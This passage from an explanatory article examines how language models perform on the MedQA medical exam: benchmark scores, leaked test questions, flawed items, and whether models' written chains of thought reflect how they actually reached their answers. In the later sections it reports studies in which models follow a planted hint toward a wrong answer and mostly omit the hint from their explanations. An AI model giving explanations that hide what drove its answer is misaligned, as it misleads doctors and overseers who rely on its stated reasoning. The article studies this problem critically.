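| 12 April 2023 | GPT-4-base | 86.1% |
| 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | 86.5% |
| 2024 | Med-Gemini | 91.1% |

Both GPT-4 scores come from prompts with five solved examples. GPT-4-base is the model before OpenAI tuned it for public use, and it beat the public version by 4.7 points, much as Codex had beaten InstructGPT. But Google's instruction tuning raised the largest PaLM model's score from 58.9% to 60.3%, so tuning doesn't always lower exam scores.

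Google announced Med-PaLM 2 on 14 March 2023. Unlike Codex, it had trained on MedQA's training questions. It scored 79.7% with five examples and 83.7% with a vote over chains of thought. Singhal and colleagues then tried a method they called ensemble refinement, which works in three steps:

- the model writes 11 explanations, each with an answer;
- it reads all 11 together with the question and writes a new explanation and answer, and it does this 33 times;
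- the most frequent of the 33 answers wins.

Here the model can consider the arguments as well as the final answer letters, which are all that an ordinary vote uses. The score rose to 85.4%. The 86.5% came from a separate version that the researchers had fine-tuned only on multiple-choice questions.

Judging by Google's search of PaLM 2's training text, leaked questions explain little of the rise in scores. The researchers found 12 MedQA test questions in the text, and without them the score would have been 85.3% instead of 85.4%. A looser search, for shared runs of 120 characters, matched 11% of the questions, and again they found little difference in accuracy. They searched for the questions without their answers, so a match doesn't mean that the model had seen the right option. OpenAI's models had other training data, so the result can't rule out that leaked questions raised Codex's score.

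Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, half a point below the 87% that Liévin and colleagues used as the expert score. The 87% comes from MMLU's creators, who took it from the 95th percentile of human exam results. It doesn't come from testing doctors on MedQA, so a model that scores 87% there hasn't necessarily matched them.

MedQA was also becoming less useful for ranking the best models. Med-PaLM 2 led GPT-4-base by 0.4 points, or about five questions, while each score has a standard error of about one point. Med-Gemini's 91.1% in 2024 was a real advance on both, but it left only about 113 wrong answers. Google's researchers also scored Med-Gemini with the flawed questions removed, and the change in its score suggests that roughly 97 of the errors were on sound questions and 16 on flawed ones. A better model could still get the 97 right, but to gain the other 16 it would have to reproduce the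 answer key's mistakes or guess missing information.

The test can still separate weak models from strong ones, for example a small open model scoring 40% from a model scoring 90%, but it no longer reliably separates models near the top. Scores of 95% and 96% differ by about 13 questions, far fewer than the roughly 94 flawed questions in the test set.

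## What the written reasoning showed, and how later tests bear on it

MedQA scores show only whether the final answer was right, so Christoffer Egeberg Hother, the July 2022 preprint's physician co-author, read 50 chains of thought that InstructGPT had written for MedQA questions. Hother checked each one for correct and incorrect examples of three skills: reasoning, recalling medical knowledge and understanding the question. One example of either kind was enough, so a chain could be marked both correct and incorrect on the same skill.

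| Found at least once | 16 chains with right answers | 34 chains with wrong answers | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning step | 15 | 20 | 35 (70%) |
| Correct recall of knowledge | 14 | 22 | 36 (72%) |
| Correct reading | 16 | 29 | 45 (90%) |
| Incorrect reasoning step | 2 | 29 | 31 (62%) |
| Incorrect or insufficient knowledge | 4 | 25 | 29 (58%) |
| Incorrect reading | 1 | 17 | 18 (36%) |

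Liévin and colleagues concluded that InstructGPT "can often read, reason, and recall expert knowledge". The counts support the claim that it can do these things, but they don't show that it did them reliably. Of the 50 chains, 35 contained sound reasoning and 31 contained faulty reasoning, so at least 16 contained both. Hother also judged 16 of the 34 wrong-answer chains (47%) inconclusive, meaning that InstructGPT never narrowed the options down to one before the closing cue made it name a letter.

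Reasoning errors appeared in 2 of the 16 chains that led to right answers and in 29 of the 34 that led to wrong ones. A model that chose an answer first and then wrote a justification for it would produce much the same counts, because a chain that argues for a wrong answer almost has to contain a mistake. The counts therefore don't establish that sound reasoning produced the right answers.

The sample also makes InstructGPT look worse than it was. Only 32% of the reviewed chains led to right answers, whereas InstructGPT got about 46% of the test set right. Weighting the two groups by their share of the test set gives a fairer rate of faulty reasoning:

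0.46 × 2/16 + 0.54 × 29/34 ≈ 0.06 + 0.46 = 0.52

With this adjustment, about 52% of InstructGPT's chains would contain a reasoning error instead of 62%, and the rate of sound reasoning would rise from 70% to 75%. The adjustment assumes that the reviewed chains are typical of their groups, which is uncertain with only 16 right answers. The chains also aren't fully independent, since the 30 that the researchers published cover ten questions, with three cues each.

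Hother, an author of the paper, was the only reader, so there is no second set of marks for comparison. The review also covers InstructGPT's zero-shot chains from July, not the five-shot chains Codex used to pass in December.

### Right and wrong chains for the same question

One of the published questions is about a nine-year-old boy with leukaemia, who has a fever and a shortage of infection-fighting white blood cells after chemotherapy. His cancer cells have swapped material between chromosomes 9 and 22. The question asks which factor most strongly indicates a poor prognosis: his age, his cytogenetics (the state of the chromosomes), the fever with the low cell count, or his initial presentation. The right answer is cytogenetics. InstructGPT chose it under one of three cues:

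- Asked for inductive reasoning, it wrote that children generally do better than adults and that the chromosomal abnormality is a bad sign. It then declared that all the factors indicated a poor prognosis, contradicting its remark about age, and chose cytogenetics without explaining why.
- Asked to think like a medical expert, it wrote that children under ten are much more likely to relapse, which is false, and chose age.
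- Asked to derive the differential diagnosis, it worked out that an infection had probably caused the fever, which was not the question. It then chose age, with a "therefore" that nothing before it supported.

InstructGPT's written reasoning described childhood as an advantage under one cue and as a danger under another, so a single chain of thought is poor evidence of the model's knowledge.

One question was about the dose of an antibiotic for a patient who needs a blood concentration of 2 mg/L, clears 15 litres an hour, absorbs 75% of each dose and takes the drug every 12 hours. The correct dose is 2 × 15 × 12 / 0.75 = 480 mg. With the medical-expert cue, InstructGPT wrote down the correct relation between concentration, clearance, dose and absorption, but then multiplied by 0.75 instead of dividing. With the plain "Let's think step by step", it calculated a dose of 0.75 mg, which was not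 among the options, and then chose 240 mg.

InstructGPT also did the opposite, reaching a right answer after a wrong argument, on a question about a six-year-old boy with painful, swollen hands, jaundice and two similar earlier episodes. The boy has sickle-cell disease, and the question asks which type of mutation fits his condition. InstructGPT attributed the jaundice to dehydration and diagnosed a chronic inflammatory condition such as arthritis or inflammatory bowel disease. It then chose a missense mutation, which swaps one building block of a protein for another. That answer is correct, but nothing in the written reasoning leads to it.

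InstructGPT may have guessed, with a one-in-four chance of success, or it may have linked the boy's symptoms to the mutation inside the network without writing down that he had sickle-cell disease. The text would be the same either way. *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, a study of the later model DeepSeek-R1, cites further examples from Maharana and others, in which models made correct predictions with faulty reasoning.

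*Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, separates a "reasoning outcome", the conclusion, from "reasoning behaviour", the logic that leads to it. Exam scores measure outcomes. Hother also examined GPT-3.5's written logic, but this could not establish whether that logic produced the answers.

### A preference for D

The letter assigned to each option, which has no medical meaning, influenced InstructGPT's answers. With the direct prompt, it chose D for 414 of the 1,273 test questions, although D was right for only 265, so at least 149 of those choices were wrong. It also chose A too rarely with this prompt. With chain-of-thought cues, it still chose D too often, and it chose B and C too rarely.

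Liévin and colleagues shuffled the options and found a similar pattern, so the preference was for the position rather than the answers the question writers had put there. They suggested that InstructGPT defaults to D when it can't work out an answer, perhaps because D is closest to where the answer goes. They suspected that A was a second default with chain-of-thought prompts, since the chains often begin by discussing it.

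Some later models resist this kind of bias. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro three solved examples in which the answer was always B. When B was the wrong answer to the next question, the models chose it only 1% to 2% of the time. But Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, found that rearranging the options lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 38.8 points. InstructGPT's scores had changed by less than two points in the equivalent test, despite its preference for D.

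### Taking away the right answer

If a model recognises the right option from similar questions in its training data, it should do worse when that option is removed. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the right option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician kept the 68 questions for which the new option was correct. Six models answered both versions, using chain-of-thought prompts without solved examples.

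| Model | Original questions | Right option replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues set too strict a standard when they argued that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions because the medicine hasn't changed. A test-taker only has to find the best option in the original version, but in the altered one they have to be confident enough to reject every specific option, including one that is nearly right. Doctors might lose points too, but the experiment had no human comparison group.

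Still, a drop of 38 points is hard to attribute to the format alone, and it suggests that the weaker models relied heavily, though not entirely, on seeing the expected answer. A model that could only recognise right options would have had to guess, and would have scored 25% at most. Even Llama 3.3 scored well above that.

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, whose developers trained them to reason at length before answering, lost the least accuracy. This is some of the better evidence that such training produces more than fluent explanations, although two models and 68 questions are too few to be conclusive. The experiment included no models from 2022. The other four models are more comparable to InstructGPT and Codex, which had no such training, but even those four are much newer.

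Another way to rule out recognition is to ask about medicine that doesn't exist. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes multiple-choice questions that Griot and others wrote about an invented organ, the Glianorex. An honest test-taker should object to such questions, but ChatGPT chose option A for one of them. When prompted to consider whether it could be wrong, it pointed out that the organ was fictional. It also recognised a newly invented disease, "Clapzym Morphistic Disorder", as fictional. The relevant knowledge was available to the model, but the multiple-choice format didn't bring it out. These are single examples, too few to estimate how often this happens.

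Merenda, Gomez-Perez and Rigau (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?*, tried to separate reasoning from recall on a larger scale. They tested 77 models on three sets of questions covering reasoning processes, resistance to cognitive biases, and the ability to judge one's own knowledge. They also labelled some questions by the type of inference needed. In the sickle-cell case, InstructGPT's chain of thought failed at inferring the disease from the symptoms, which is abduction (finding the most likely explanation). Going from the disease to its known mutation is deduction.

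Most of the 77 models performed poorly, and neither specialised training nor elaborate prompts enabled the small ones to do well. Larger models did better but still had clear limitations. Liévin and colleagues had also found in 2022 that size mattered, as two smaller GPT-3 models scored no more than 27.9% on MedQA, barely better than guessing.

### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects the process that led to the answer, whether or not it is medically correct. Reading the text, as Hother did, can't show whether an explanation is faithful. As *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out, a checklist verifies what a model stated but not why, so a test of faithfulness has to change something and observe the effect.

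In the clearest test of this kind, Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to 100 MedQA questions. When the hint was wrong, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of these cases, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. Following a user's hint may be reasonable, but leaving it out of the explanation is harder to defend, because a doctor reading the medical argument would not know where the answer came from.

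In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues had the models list up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer, which the researchers took as a sign that the steps were often justifications after the fact. They also noted that a removal was more likely to correct a wrong answer than to make a right one wrong.

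This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Exam cases usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a careful doctor would often give the same answer with one clue missing. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing single steps gives only a lower limit on how much the steps influence the answer. The comparison of rates also rests on very few questions, because GPT-5 had only about eight wrong answers that could be corrected, while 92 right ones could be spoiled. Average accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points for all three models, so the quoted clues were of some use.

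Xu and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 14 models and about 364,000 generated answers to questions from MedQA and three other sets. Eleven were open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers changed clinical details in the questions, such as "reports fever" to "does not report fever", or a child's age to an elderly person's. In 72.9% of cases, the open models neither mentioned the new detail in their written reasoning nor changed their answers.

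Keeping the same answer after a question was altered was usually acceptable. Two clinicians checked 197 altered questions and never agreed that the right answer had clearly changed; for 98.5% of them, both judged that it was unchanged or that the case was ambiguous. The chains are more concerning because they mentioned the new detail only 10.5% of the time. In one case, the researchers changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form, but the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 still reasoned about the acute form. A model can take a detail into account without writing it down, but a chain that discusses the wrong condition is a poor record of how the model read the question.

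The researchers also cut the chains in half, deleted or reordered steps, or changed a key word, and let the models continue from there. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 points for 11 of the 14 models. This means the models could do without a particular piece of text. They may still have used their chains, because they could see the question and so could repair the damaged argument or start again.

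Xu and colleagues compared answers with and without chains of thought. For the nine open models without special reasoning training, the median change in score from using chains of thought was −0.4 points. Similarly, a single chain of thought had not raised Codex's MedQA score in 2022.

They call such chains "decorative", meaning that the text doesn't influence the final letter. This is a weaker criticism than calling them unfaithful, because decorative text doesn't necessarily misdescribe how the model reached its answer, and it may still help a reader check that answer. But some of their own figures don't fit the label well. Llama 3.1 lost 12.1 points when it wrote out its reasoning, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 lost 10.7. Text with no influence on the answer shouldn't lower the score that much, unless the longer output caused formatting errors.

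In the 2022 study, too, the written reasoning probably influenced the answers of both InstructGPT and Codex. It lowered InstructGPT's PubMedQA score by about 13 points, and voting over many chains of reasoning raised Codex's scores. Neither Afolabi and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested these two models, so it is unknown how faithfully the chains described their influence on the answers.

### Clinical cases in stages

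MedQA questions provide all the relevant facts at once, along with a short list of answers, whereas doctors have to decide what to ask, which diagnoses to consider and which tests to order. Rao and others at the hospital group Mass General Brigham tested these stages in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026). They gave 21 general-purpose models 29 standardised cases, releasing the information step by step. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, medical students scored each stage against the MSD Manual, a medical reference work.

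Technology Networks reported that every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given the full information. This is good evidence that recent models can combine the facts of a case, even without the answer options that make MedQA easier. High exam scores were routine by then. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, the three models from the hint experiment and Grok-4 each scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam.

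The models did much worse at the earlier stages, particularly at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms. They tended to settle on a single answer too soon, according to 2 Minute Medicine (2026). In 2022, by contrast, InstructGPT typically went wrong by failing to choose between the options even though it had all the facts, which happened in nearly half of its wrong-answer chains.
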